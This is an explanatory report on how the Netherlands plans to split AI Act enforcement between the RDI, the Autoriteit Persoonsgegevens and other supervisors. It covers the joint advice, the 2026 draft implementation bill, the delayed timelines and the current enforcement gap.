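# How the RDI and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens divide AI supervision in the Netherlands

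## The two authorities and the choice that EU law requires

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state, but it leaves most of the enforcement to national authorities that each country must choose. In the Netherlands, the choice mainly concerns the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the data protection authority. Both already deal with AI under older laws. In 2023 and 2024 they jointly advised the government on how to divide the new work, and in April 2026 the government published a draft law that largely follows their advice. Parliament has not yet passed it, and neither body can enforce the AI Act until it does.

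### The RDI: networks and equipment

The RDI supervises telecom networks, radio equipment and the security of digital infrastructure. It is a service of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, so Dutch statutes give the powers to the minister and RDI officials exercise them. The draft implementation law, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, therefore assigns tasks to "Onze Minister" (Our Minister). The government's accompanying letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026), assigns the same tasks to the RDI.

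The RDI can already check algorithms that affect the stability and security of telecom networks. It also supervises radio equipment under the Telecommunications Act, which implements the EU directives on radio equipment and electromagnetic compatibility. If a wireless device breaks those rules, the RDI can act whether or not the device contains AI, but it cannot yet act on the ground that the device's AI violates the AI Act.

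The RDI has also built up some AI expertise of its own. In its *Position Paper rondetafelgesprek over toezicht en normuitleg AI*, written while the joint advice was still in preparation, it told members of parliament that its inspectors already assess the risks of AI in their regular work and that it runs a laboratory for AI safety and security. It had also issued guidance with the national cyber security centre on building general-purpose AI into other systems. It took part in European standardisation and chaired a national working group of more than 20 supervisors. This experience explains why the government asked an inspectorate for networks and equipment for advice on AI, although the experience did not give the RDI any power over AI as such.

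### The AP: personal data, and since 2023 algorithms in general

The AP is an independent authority that enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data, against companies and government bodies, including ministries. If an algorithm processes personal data unlawfully, unfairly or without transparency, the AP can issue a warning, halt the processing or impose a fine. It has used these powers on AI, taking action over the algorithm that DUO, the student finance agency, used to look for student grant fraud. It also fined Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, for violations that included collecting biometric data without consent. The AP cites the Clearview case in *Bouwen aan de waardengedreven inzet van AI-systemen* (2024).

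In January 2023 the AP gained a second role, as coordinating supervisor of algorithms. The governing parties had agreed on this in their coalition agreement, and the AP set up a separate department for it, the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (DCA). The interior ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023) justified the role to parliament on the grounds that AI and algorithms often span several sectors or statutes, while most supervisors work within one. The department therefore covers discrimination, arbitrary decisions, lack of transparency, and manipulation as well as privacy.

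The ministry and the AP agreed on three goals for the DCA:

- to identify and analyse risks of algorithms that cut across sectors, and to report on them;
- to strengthen cooperation between supervisors;
- to arrive at shared explanations of the rules, and at guidance for those who have to follow them.

The DCA has published a report on AI and algorithm risks in the Netherlands twice a year since July 2023. Since May 2023 supervisors have met in an "Algorithm and AI Chamber", which had convened ten times by October 2024. Experts had warned that another complaints desk might leave the public with too many, so the DCA did not open one. Instead, it set out to map the existing desks and find out whether people could locate them.

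The AP's coordinating tasks include no power to issue orders or fines. The ministry described these new tasks as coordinating, signalling and supporting, and as additional to the AP's regular supervision of personal data. For enforcement, it pointed to powers that supervisors already had, such as the AP's own under the GDPR, and it stressed that the other supervisors' powers remained intact. If the DCA finds that a type of algorithm discriminates, it can publish the risk and alert colleagues, but a supervisor with its own legal basis has to take the case.

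### What the AI Act regulates, and what it leaves open

The AI Act sorts AI by risk, and the sorting matters here because different authorities suit different categories.

The AI Act bans a number of practices outright, including manipulative AI and the untargeted scraping of facial images. It also sets requirements for high-risk systems, including rules on risk management and data handling. A system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first is through a product that falls under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside inspection under that law, such as certain machines, medical devices or radio equipment. The second is through the system's use. Annex III lists some 30 specific uses in eight fields, including education, employment, policing and migration.

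A lighter set of duties requires transparency, so that people can know they are dealing with a chatbot or that an image is a deepfake. The last category is general-purpose models, the large models behind services such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Member states have little to decide here because the European Commission supervises these models through its AI Office. The Raad voor de rechtspraak (the Dutch Council for the Judiciary) pointed in its *Advies conceptwetsvoorstel uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026) to EU amendments that would in some circumstances also give the AI Office sole authority over an AI system built on such a model, if the same provider developed both.

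For everything else, each country must appoint one or more market surveillance authorities. In product law, these bodies check whether goods on the market meet EU rules and can order them corrected or withdrawn. For Annex I products, the Act's default is the authorities that already supervise those products, and it also indicates who should supervise financial institutions. A government may depart from this if it gives reasons, but the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat saw no reason to do so. For policing, migration, the courts and democratic processes, the Act sets special conditions, above all on independence, which limits the choice when one of the candidates is part of a ministry. Each country must also name a single point of contact and appoint notifying authorities, which approve the outside organisations that test AI systems.

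The real choice therefore concerns the banned practices, the transparency duties and most of Annex III. No existing inspectorate fully covers these areas, and the bill assigns most of them to the AP.

### Two kinds of supervision

The AP and a market surveillance authority can examine the same system for different things. If software ranks job applicants, for example, the AP checks under the GDPR whether there is a lawful basis for using the applicants' data, whether the data are accurate and whether the software uses more of them than it needs. If the system makes decisions about people, the organisation must be able to explain the underlying logic and the expected consequences. The AP supervises the processing of the data, and whoever decides on that processing is responsible for it, in this case usually the employer.

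Under the AI Act, the authority first examines the system itself. It checks whether the maker managed the risks, including the risk of discrimination, whether there is documentation, and whether a human can intervene. A failure on these points can lead to measures against the product wherever it is sold, not only at one employer. The Act also places duties on those who use high-risk systems, including employers, but much of the responsibility shifts to the maker.

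The AI Act and the GDPR each cover some systems that the other does not. A safety component in a machine may handle no personal data, in which case the GDPR does not apply to it. Many algorithms process personal data but fall outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system, or outside its high-risk category. *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' February 2025 paper for the Dutch Senate, notes that government bodies had marked only 25 of the 700 algorithms in the public register as high-risk AI. The authority attributed this partly to doubts about what counts as an AI system, so the true number may be higher.

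The two laws overlap in places. Public bodies and some companies will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects they can combine this with the data protection assessment the GDPR already requires.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Under the Act's original staged timetable, the rules for Annex III uses were to start in August 2026 and those for Annex I products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the "omnibus", to simplify the Act. The Council and the European Parliament reached agreement on the package in May 2026, delaying the high-risk rules. *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) gives December 2027 as the new starting date for the strict rules on high-risk uses, and the Raad voor de rechtspraak expects the whole Act to apply by 2028 at the latest.

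| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Who can enforce it in the Netherlands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025; ban on "nudify" apps from 2 December 2026 | No Dutch authority yet |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | European Commission, since 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | No Dutch authority yet |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | December 2027 | Not yet applicable |
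| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2028 at the latest | Not yet applicable |

The August 2026 dates come from *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* (Monterie, 2026). The omnibus did not postpone everything, and it added a ban on nudify apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes.

### The bill, and what nobody can enforce until it passes

Member states had to appoint their supervisors by August 2025. The Dutch government openly acknowledged missing that date, saying that it preferred to design the system carefully and accepted that the law would be late. In March 2026, the AP urged the new government to speed up and said it was concerned about the lack of progress in designing supervision, as reported in MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026).

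The consultation opened on 20 April 2026 and ran for six weeks. At the same time, the bill entered a round of mandatory tests, in which all the intended supervisors examine whether they can carry out and enforce it and several advisory bodies comment on it. The Raad voor de rechtspraak delivered its advice on 15 July. It had no serious objections but wanted a clearer division of responsibilities between the AP and the procurator general at the Supreme Court, the intended supervisor for AI in most courts. After the tests, a revised text goes to the cabinet and then to the Council of State, which advises on all legislation. The government can submit the bill to the House of Representatives only after these steps, and the Senate must then approve it too.

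The government also will not submit the bill until it has found all the money for it. At the start of December 2026, the AP's share was still not settled, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Meldingen van AI-naaktbeelden vertienvoudigd* (2026), a news item based on reporting by the broadcaster RTL. The item also reports that the law is expected in the course of 2027.

The bill, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, would allow the supervisors' staff to obtain an AI system under a false identity in order to examine it. With permission from an investigating judge, they could enter a home or, where there is no other effective remedy for a serious risk, order someone to take content offline. The supervisors could also impose fines up to the maximums in the AI Act. For Annex I products, the bill instead adds the AI rules to existing product laws. The RDI's new powers over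 AI in radio equipment would therefore be in the Telecommunications Act, alongside its current powers.

None of these powers exists yet, although some of the duties already apply. The legal position is clearest in Rajkowski and Beljaarts (2024), *Vragen van het lid Rajkowski (VVD) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken*, an exchange between a member of parliament and the minister. Beljaarts explained that a supervisor needs a basis in a Dutch act before it can use its powers. Until then, a breach of the bans is still unlawful, and a victim can go to the civil courts. He added that a supervisor, once appointed, could if necessary enforce with retroactive effect. He did not say whether this would include fines, so his answer gives little certainty to a company deciding today whether to comply.

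Offering a nudify app has been illegal throughout the EU since 2 December 2026, but because of the gap, no Dutch authority can yet act against a Dutch provider on that ground. Making a sexual deepfake of someone without consent is already a crime in the Netherlands. The AP could also in principle examine such an app under the GDPR, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data. It would then have to show that the provider processed the pictures unlawfully, whereas under the AI Act, showing that the app is on offer would be enough.

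For now the gap mostly affects the AP, because the bill assigns it supervision of most of the duties that already apply. The RDI's intended fields, such as critical infrastructure and radio equipment, fall under the high-risk rules that the omnibus postponed. In the meantime both authorities can inform and prepare. The AP, for example, has published guidance on the fundamental rights assessment and invited organisations to try it out in a pilot. If the law takes effect before December 2027, the supervisors will have their powers in time for the high-risk rules. If it takes effect later, the gap will extend to hiring, education, policing and the other fields of Annex III.

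## Three ways to divide the work, and the one the government chose

Hiring, education and several other Annex III fields are among the areas where the government was freest to choose a supervisor. It could have given each field to the inspectorate that already works there, or given as much as possible to one authority. The AP and the RDI advised a mixture in which existing inspectorates keep the products they know and the AP takes on most of Annex III. The government adopted most of this advice, so the reasoning behind it also explains most of the bill.

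### Each field to the supervisor that knows it

The argument for sector supervisors is that the risk of an AI system depends on where and how people use it. A system that scores tests may do little harm if teachers treat the score as one indication among several, but a lot if the score alone decides which school a pupil goes to. An education inspector is well placed to see how a school uses the score. Schools and companies would also deal with a supervisor they already know, which was one of the government's aims.

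*3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur, 2024) contains all three letters of the joint advice. In the November 2023 letter, the two bodies agreed that supervisors have to assess AI in the context of its use. They considered the nearest sector supervisor a serious candidate for each field of Annex III, but warned that its role and reach might have to change.

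In its *Consultatiereactie* of 28 May 2026, the banking association NVB welcomed the large role that the bill gives to the two financial supervisors, the Autoriteit Financiële Markten (AFM), which supervises conduct on financial markets, and De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank. Under the bill, the AP supervises AI that a bank uses to recruit or manage staff, but the NVB would prefer the AFM and DNB to do this, because they know the sector and because the requirements for high-risk systems are the same throughout Annex III. It also pointed out that the AI Act itself refers to financial supervisors for AI at financial institutions.

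That reference does not help the NVB much, because it covers only AI directly connected with financial services. Recruitment software is not, and a financial supervisor has no obvious advantage in judging whether it treats job applicants fairly. The argument is much stronger for credit scoring. Financial law already regulates lending, and on some points the AI Act presumes that an institution complies if it follows the financial rules. The AP and the RDI therefore thought that the same supervisor should apply both sets of rules. The NVB itself asked whether the benefits of sector supervision would outweigh a possible increase in the levies that banks pay to fund the AFM and DNB.

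### As few authorities as possible

The argument for concentrating supervision is that the requirements are the same in every field, so one authority could apply them uniformly and would have to build up the expertise only once. In the RDI's *Supervision of AI systems requires collaboration and must be arranged quickly*, a joint statement from June 2024, AP chairman Aleid Wolfsen used this argument for giving most of Annex III to the AP. He thought it more efficient to bundle the specialist knowledge needed to check how companies train AI and whether people can understand and control it. He added that companies developing such AI often serve more than one sector. If a company sold the same ranking software to universities and employers, for example, the education and labour inspectorates might interpret the same requirement differently.

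Dividing supervision in the financial sector would require extra coordination. The AFM licenses some lenders and DNB licenses others, according to the AFM's *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), a letter of 11 June on whether the AFM can carry out the bill. Both supervisors would apply the same rules on credit scoring, so they would have to agree on which systems are high-risk and what counts as a violation. The AFM expects to need an additional cooperation protocol with DNB for this. It probably also needs agreements with the AP, the RDI and the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the national human rights institute.

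But concentrating all AI supervision in one authority would be hard to reconcile with the AI Act's preference for existing supervisors of products and financial institutions. It would also create a new overlap. For example, the labour inspectorate would still inspect a lift, while the AI authority inspected the software that keeps the lift safe. The government wanted to avoid having several supervisors for one product. Wolfsen did not ask for complete concentration either, and the joint advice left products with their existing supervisors.

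### How the joint advice reached a mixture

The AP and the RDI prepared the advice with some 20 other supervisors. The Inspectieraad, the council of Dutch inspectorates, and the Algorithm and AI Chamber approved all three letters. Their approval matters because the AP was advising on its own future tasks and would get most of the new work under the advice. The inspectorates that might have claimed parts of Annex III accepted this outcome on condition that every supervisor involved got enough money and staff.

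When the first letter appeared in November 2023, the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The two bodies proposed that the RDI coordinate the supervision of AI in existing products and build up expertise on product safety. The AP would do the same for the uses listed in Annex III, with expertise on fundamental rights. They thought these roles matched each organisation's core competences. The market surveillance authority in each field would still lead enforcement, and for Annex III the letter left open whether that would be a sector supervisor or one broad authority. The two bodies concluded that the Netherlands would need a broad authority in any case, because some uses, such as decisions on access to public services, do not fall under any one sector supervisor.

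The supervisors then compared the options field by field. In a series of workshops they drew up a sheet for each category of Annex III, and they listed the goals, mandate and powers of every supervisor with a connection to it. The second letter, of May 2024, reported that in most fields a sector supervisor was not the obvious choice. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur gave several reasons:

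- Sector supervisors have a good view of how schools, employers and government bodies use AI. Market surveillance also covers providers, importers and distributors, and these may be outside the sector altogether.
- A market surveillance authority must be able to remove a system from the market, under EU product rules that most sector supervisors do not apply.
- Sector supervisors protect some specific fundamental rights, whereas the AI Act concerns a wide range of them, including equal treatment, privacy and legal protection.
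- Each sector supervisor would need a much broader mandate and its own AI specialists, with the costs that go with them.

The bill gives the AFM a role because it already knows the financial sector. Yet the AFM wrote in a 2026 letter that it could hardly use its existing methods of product supervision for credit scoring models and would have to build new expertise. If a regulator with long experience of financial products has to do this, the education inspectorate probably will too.

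Much of the reasoning also applies to the AP, which was not a market surveillance authority in 2024 either. The second letter acknowledged that the AP would have to prepare for a way of working that differs from GDPR supervision. The advantage of choosing the AP was that the Netherlands would have to build this capacity in one place instead of in several inspectorates. The AP's algorithm department was also already identifying risks across sectors, and under the GDPR the AP already supervised many AI providers, including IT companies, as well as the organisations using AI.

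For policing, migration and the administration of justice, the AI Act limits the choice of supervisor to the data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions of the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement. The AP was a less obvious choice for emergency services, where AI may help decide how urgent a call is. A mistake there can harm someone's health, and the AP has no medical expertise comparable to that of the health care inspectorate. The two bodies still recommended the AP, but said it should work closely with that inspectorate and the Justice and Security Inspectorate.

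They made exceptions for finance and critical infrastructure. The AFM and DNB would supervise credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, where these are financial services. The RDI and the transport inspectorate ILT would share critical infrastructure. In most cases, the RDI would supervise digital infrastructure, gas, heating and electricity, and the ILT would supervise road traffic and water. In borderline cases, they would discuss which approach was most practical.

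### Why the AP would get the bans and the transparency duties

The second letter also recommended the AP for all the banned practices. The case is strongest for the bans on certain forms of biometric identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition, facial image scraping and predictive policing, because these are closely related to high-risk uses that the AP would supervise anyway. Emotion recognition, for instance, is in principle banned at work and at school but high-risk in many other places. A single supervisor would keep companies from getting conflicting answers about the ban and the high-risk rules. Several of these bans also use concepts from the GDPR.

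The reasons for choosing the AP were weaker for manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people and social scoring. The two bodies cited a connection with privacy and surveillance, and the efficiency of keeping the bans together. The Autoriteit Consument en Markt (ACM), the consumer and competition authority, would have been a reasonable alternative for manipulation because it already enforces rules against misleading consumers. The letter recommended that the AP work closely with the ACM. The government later acknowledged that manipulation often, but not always, involves personal data. Its main reason for choosing the AP was to avoid fragmenting supervision further.

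In the third letter, of November 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the RDI compared giving supervision of the transparency duties to one authority with dividing it along the lines of Annexes I and III. Many chatbots and image generators are not high-risk, so dividing supervision this way would leave them without a supervisor unless the government appointed another authority. Other systems are useful in several fields and would get several supervisors. The transparency duties also have a different purpose from the high-risk rules. They are meant to prevent deception and protect trust in information, while the high-risk rules make providers control risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

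One authority would therefore be clearer for companies. The AP was the preferred candidate because it has a broad role in Annex III and experience with transparency under the GDPR. Financial institutions would again be an exception, and the AP would have to coordinate with the ACM and the media regulator on matters such as disinformation.

The third letter also completed the advice on products. The five inspectorates that already supervise the products in Annex I would also supervise the AI in them. If an AI system did not fit within one inspectorate's domain, the RDI would take up the case in consultation with the others and would need a legal power to do so.

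### The division in the bill

The Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) followed the same reasoning in the letter accompanying the bill. Organisations keep the supervisor they know where it is suitable, and the AP supervises the rest, separately from its GDPR supervision. This arrangement has ten market surveillance authorities.

| Authority | Annex I products | Annex III uses | Other rules |
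|---|---|---|---|
| AP | None | Biometrics, education, employment, access to benefits and essential services, emergency services, policing, migration, democratic processes; credit scoring and insurance pricing outside financial services | Banned practices and transparency duties, except at financial institutions where the AFM or DNB is responsible |
| RDI | Radio equipment | Critical infrastructure, with the ILT | None of the bans or transparency duties |
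| ILT (transport) | Recreational craft, cableways | Critical infrastructure, with the RDI | None |
| NVWA (food and consumer products) | Toys, gas appliances; machines and protective equipment for consumers | None | None |
| Arbeidsinspectie (labour) | Lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres; machines and protective equipment for professionals | None | None |
| IGJ (health care) | Medical devices, including in vitro diagnostics | None | None |
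| AFM | None | Credit scoring and insurance pricing in financial services, with DNB | Transparency duties and some bans at financial institutions |
| DNB | None | Credit scoring and insurance pricing in financial services, with the AFM | Some bans at financial institutions |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | None | AI used in the administration of justice by most courts and by the procurator general's own office | None |
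| Chair of the Council of State's judicial division | None | AI used in the administration of justice by that division | None |

Article 1.2 of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* excludes AI in Annex I products from the bill's general chapters on supervision and enforcement because amended product laws cover it, including the Commodities Act (for toys and lifts) and the Medical Devices Act. Article 2.2 assigns supervision of Annex III, the bans and the transparency duties. It also makes the AP, the AFM and DNB responsible for AI literacy, the duty of organisations to ensure that their staff know enough about AI.

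Article 2.2 does not yet fully divide the work between the supervisors. A ministerial regulation will determine which companies fall under the AP, the AFM or DNB where the bill names more than one of them, and which critical infrastructure falls under the RDI or the ILT. The NVB warned that until the regulation does so, it may be unclear which supervisor is competent in a particular case.

### The RDI's narrow product remit

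The RDI supervises only one of the twelve product groups in the government's overview, radio equipment, so its association with product safety can give the wrong impression of its enforcement powers. The labour inspectorate has a part in supervising five groups and the NVWA in four. The Telecommunications Act also covers electromagnetic compatibility, but the AI powers that the bill would add to it apply only where the radio equipment directive does.

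Even a wireless device that needs an outside inspection is high-risk only if the AI is the product itself or a safety component. So an ordinary phone with an AI assistant would not fall under the RDI's high-risk supervision merely because it is a phone.

Critical infrastructure adds to the RDI's work, but here too the scope is limited. The AI Act defines critical infrastructure differently from the EU laws on cybersecurity and on the resilience of critical services, so operators of some infrastructure that those laws treat as critical can use AI without meeting the high-risk requirements. The RDI would also approve the conformity assessment bodies for biometric systems, except for systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities. The AP would supervise the biometric systems themselves.

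### Where the government departed from the advice

The government departed most clearly from the joint advice on AI in the courts. In May 2024 the AP and the RDI had proposed that the AP supervise AI in the administration of justice, while noting that supervision must not affect judicial independence and that this needed further study. The government instead chose the procurator general at the Supreme Court and the chair of the Council of State's judicial division, which raised the number of authorities from the eight in the joint advice to ten.

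The choice keeps an outside regulator away from judges' work, but it also makes supervision much lighter. Article 2.5 of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* denies these two supervisors the bill's powers to impose fines and issue orders. Someone who believes a court has violated the AI Act can ask the procurator general to take the matter to the Supreme Court, which can investigate and give a reasoned decision. The complaint may not concern the content of a judgment. Both supervisors would also be responsible for AI in their own organisation, which makes it harder to show that supervision is impartial.

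The government did not adopt the RDI's role as a fallback for products either. The bill lets the RDI coordinate and share its expertise, but does not let it take over a case that spans several product domains. The joint advice gave the example of a professional machine whose AI fails and makes food unsafe. The machine falls under the labour inspectorate, while food safety falls under the NVWA. The advice did not resolve who would be responsible, and the bill leaves that to the existing product laws.

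The third letter recommended the AFM for the bans on manipulation and exploitation at financial institutions, and left the other bans to the AP. The bill goes further in finance by also naming DNB for the banned practices, and the AFM expects to share responsibility with DNB for the bans on certain forms of profiling and crime prediction. For the transparency duties, the government's letter names the AFM and DNB, but the bill names only the AFM and the AP.

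In June 2026, the AFM objected to how supervision would be divided between itself and DNB, the other financial supervisor. It was positive about much of the bill and did not dispute the share of the AP or the RDI. For high-risk systems, the division would depend mainly on which supervisor licenses the company. The AFM would supervise the credit models of lenders it licenses, while DNB would supervise those of banks. The AFM considers this inconsistent with the Dutch "twin peaks" model, in which it supervises how financial companies treat their customers and DNB supervises whether they are financially sound. It wants the government to appoint both supervisors for the bans and the high-risk rules, each within its own role.

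The objection is reasonable, because a credit model can treat an applicant unfairly without endangering the bank. The AFM would already supervise transparency and some bans at about 340 banks, insurers and pension funds licensed by DNB. If it found a violation, the cause might be in an AI system that only DNB could examine under the high-risk rules. Appointing both would close that gap, but banks would then have two supervisors for the same credit model. The AFM considers the bill workable with the current division if the supervisors cooperate closely, the rules on confidentiality and publication become clearer, and the AFM has enough staff.

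## Whether the privacy regulator should also supervise AI products

The AFM's objections concern only the financial sector. The bill also raises the broader question of whether a data protection authority should be a market surveillance authority. Under the bill, the AP would treat software for hiring or marking exams as a product, though it would not inspect lifts or toys.

### What the AP knows about algorithms

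The main argument for the AP is that it already deals with the kind of harm most of Annex III is meant to prevent. Most of the listed uses are high-risk because they can lead to discrimination or to unfair decisions about jobs, benefits or education. The AP has investigated such cases, including the fraud checks at DUO. According to the AP's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2024* (Wolfsen, Verdier and Mur, 2025), the education minister took measures to compensate for the damage and improve the checks, partly in response to the AP's interim findings. In 2024 the AP also advised the tax authority on whether the automated handling of tax returns requires additional legislation.

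The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) wrote in a position paper that many of the algorithms and AI systems investigated have shortcomings, for instance in how organisations control the risk of discrimination. But this experience comes from GDPR cases, in which the AP examined what an organisation did with people's data, so it is weaker evidence that the AP can judge a maker's risk management before anyone has been harmed.

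Where AI involves no personal data, as with some manipulative systems, the AP would have only its new powers under the AI Act. There may be fewer such cases than it seems. The AP contributed to an opinion on AI models that the European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's data protection authorities cooperate, adopted in December 2024. According to the *Jaarverslag 2024*, the board will not readily assume that an AI model is anonymous, so the GDPR may apply to the model itself as well as to its training data.

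The bill would also broaden the AP's outlook somewhat by extending its advisory council's role to trustworthy AI, including health, safety and support for innovation (Article 6.1 of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*).

### Independence in policing, migration and elections

Article 74(8) of the AI Act gives the AP its strongest legal claim to supervise AI products. It limits the choice of supervisor for AI used in policing, migration, the courts and democratic processes, including biometric systems used for those purposes. Any supervisor other than the data protection authority must meet the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement. For example, it must be free from outside instructions and have its own staff and budget.

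The AP already has to meet these conditions. In a letter of May 2023, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023) pointed out that the EU Charter and the Lisbon Treaty guarantee its independence, and that the GDPR and the directive require it to be complete. The RDI is part of a ministry, so it could not take on this work in its present form.

The case for choosing the AP to supervise AI in education, employment and emergency services rests on efficiency, not on Article 74(8). The AP has to build up market surveillance for policing and migration anyway.

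In July 2024, the European Data Protection Board recommended that data protection authorities supervise the AI systems covered by Article 74(8). It also asked member states to consider giving them the other Annex III uses, particularly where a system is likely to affect people's rights over their personal data, and said the authorities would need more staff and money. Because the board's members are drawn from these authorities, its statement is stronger evidence that they are willing to do the work than that they are suited to it.

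A country can also try to meet the conditions without its data protection authorities, as Germany's government did in a draft law published in September 2025. The draft named the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms, energy and other networks, as supervisor, with an independent chamber inside it for the fields covered by Article 74(8). The German data protection authorities objected because they believe they were meant to supervise those fields under the AI Act. But Germany has a federal data protection commissioner and separate authorities in the states, so choosing them could have divided supervision among many bodies. The Netherlands has only the AP, so choosing the data protection authority is easier there.

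The Dutch bill would make the AP less independent in some fields than in others. Article 6.2 would let the Minister of Economic Affairs set rules on what information the AP must provide about its AI Act work. The minister could also adopt policy rules on cooperation between supervisors, real-world testing and the regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which supervisors advise developers before a system reaches the market. Neither power would apply to systems covered by Article 74(8) of the AI Act.

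The policy rules could not cover enforcement in any field. The minister could use them to influence how the AP runs the sandbox for a company that makes hiring software, but not to tell the AP whether to fine that company. The Minister of Finance would get a similar power over the AFM and DNB.

### Product supervision as new work

The joint advice noted only that market surveillance differs from GDPR supervision. The AFM was more specific about what would be new when it assessed its own part of the bill. It would supervise the AI system itself, under rules more detailed than the broad standards of financial law. It would also have to approve some test plans in advance and set up a desk where companies report serious incidents. The AP would get the same tasks for many more uses of AI, and the GDPR, like financial law, relies largely on broad standards.

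One new task is to check whether a system is high-risk. Meuwese and Wolswinkel (2024), in *De Europese AI-verordening*, explain that a system in an Annex III field can be exempt from the high-risk requirements if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. A company could argue that its software only sorts job applications and that a recruiter makes the choice. The AP would have to find out whether that is true, and its experience with automated decisions would help. Under the bill, it could take measures if the company had classified the system wrongly.

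Cross-border cases also work differently. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment usually leads the case. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can restrict a system in its own country and then notify the Commission and the other member states, which can object. The AP would be freer to act against a foreign company, but it would have to learn a procedure that product inspectorates have used for years.

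A traditional product inspectorate would not necessarily be a better choice. The EU treaties contain a specific power to legislate on data protection but none for AI, so the EU based the AI Act on its power over the internal market. Meuwese and Wolswinkel therefore call product safety law a second-best basis for the Act. They also note that AI is not a product in the classic sense, because one company may develop a model, another may adapt it and a third may build it into its software. An inspectorate used to finished goods would also have to learn to deal with this. The RDI, which has experience with products, told members of parliament that no supervisor can oversee AI systems on its own.

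### A separate department and a veto

The government's answer is to keep the two kinds of supervision apart inside the AP. In its letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat wrote that AI Act supervision would be independent of GDPR supervision and equal to it in rank. Article 6.1 of the bill contains the main rules:

- One board member, who may not be the chair, is responsible for the AI Act tasks.
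- A decision on those tasks is valid only if that member has voted for it.
- The AP separates the staff who carry out these tasks from the staff who do its other work. Management services and support units can remain shared.

The voting rule gives the responsible member a veto, but not the power to decide alone. If the board has three members, as in 2024, and decides by majority, the other two could reject a measure against an AI company but could not impose one against the responsible member's will. The rule therefore protects companies against an AI Act decision driven by the AP's privacy side, but does less for a responsible member who wants to act and cannot persuade the others.

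Such protection may be useful, because the AP has read the law too strictly before. In a case about the Dutch tennis association KNLTB, it held that a purely commercial interest could not be a "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's grounds for processing personal data. The *Jaarverslag 2024* acknowledges that the EU's Court of Justice decided otherwise in 2024. One lost case does not show that the AP is generally too strict, and the AI Act has its own concepts. But a company that disagrees with the AP about the GDPR would have some assurance, because another board member must approve any measure under the AI Act.

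Under the bill, the AP's chair could vote on AI Act decisions but could not be the member responsible for them. This restriction has become more relevant since Geert Potjewijd was appointed chair. Monterie (2026) reports in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* that he defended TikTok, Uber, Meta and Booking.com as a lawyer. Bits of Freedom and other privacy organisations think this background harms the AP's credibility, while others regard it as useful expertise.

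Members of parliament from the Christian Democratic party CDA have asked how the separation will work in practice. Their question appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a list of written questions about the government's letter. Article 6.1 leaves much of this to the AP and does not specify how many people the AI Act department gets or what information its inspectors may pass on to their GDPR colleagues.

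It is harder to decide whether the AP's AI Act department should share what it finds with the GDPR department. If inspectors discover that a company trained its hiring software on unlawfully obtained CVs, telling the GDPR department benefits the public. But companies may be less open with the AI Act department if anything they disclose can lead to a GDPR case. Strictly separating the departments would reassure companies, though it would also lose some of the efficiency for which the government chose the AP.

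### Three roles in one organisation

The AP is also one of the Dutch fundamental rights authorities. Article 77 of the AI Act lets these public bodies, which already enforce fundamental rights law, obtain documentation on high-risk AI when they need it for that work. Under the bill, the AP would have three roles in relation to the same AI system.

| Role | What the AP examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
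| GDPR enforcer | Whether an organisation processes personal data lawfully | Issue warnings, halt the processing, impose fines |
| Market surveillance authority | Whether an AI system, its maker and its users comply with the AI Act | Order correction or withdrawal, impose fines |
| Fundamental rights authority | Whether high-risk AI infringes the rights that the AP already protects | Obtain AI Act documentation and, if that is not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to have the system tested |

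The third role mainly supports the first, because the rights law the AP enforces is data protection law. Combining the roles can save time. If a hiring system's documentation does not show whether the system discriminates, the AP's GDPR investigators could ask their own colleagues for a test instead of going to another organisation.

The same combination removes some outside checks. A market surveillance authority has to consult the relevant fundamental rights authority before acting against a system that meets all the requirements of the AI Act but still endangers fundamental rights. Where the right at stake is data protection, the AP would be consulting itself.

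Something similar would happen in the sandbox. Developers there may reuse personal data collected for another purpose if certain conditions are met. Under Article 4.1 of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, the AP advises the responsible market surveillance authority on whether they are. For education or employment, that authority would be the AP, so it would be advising itself.

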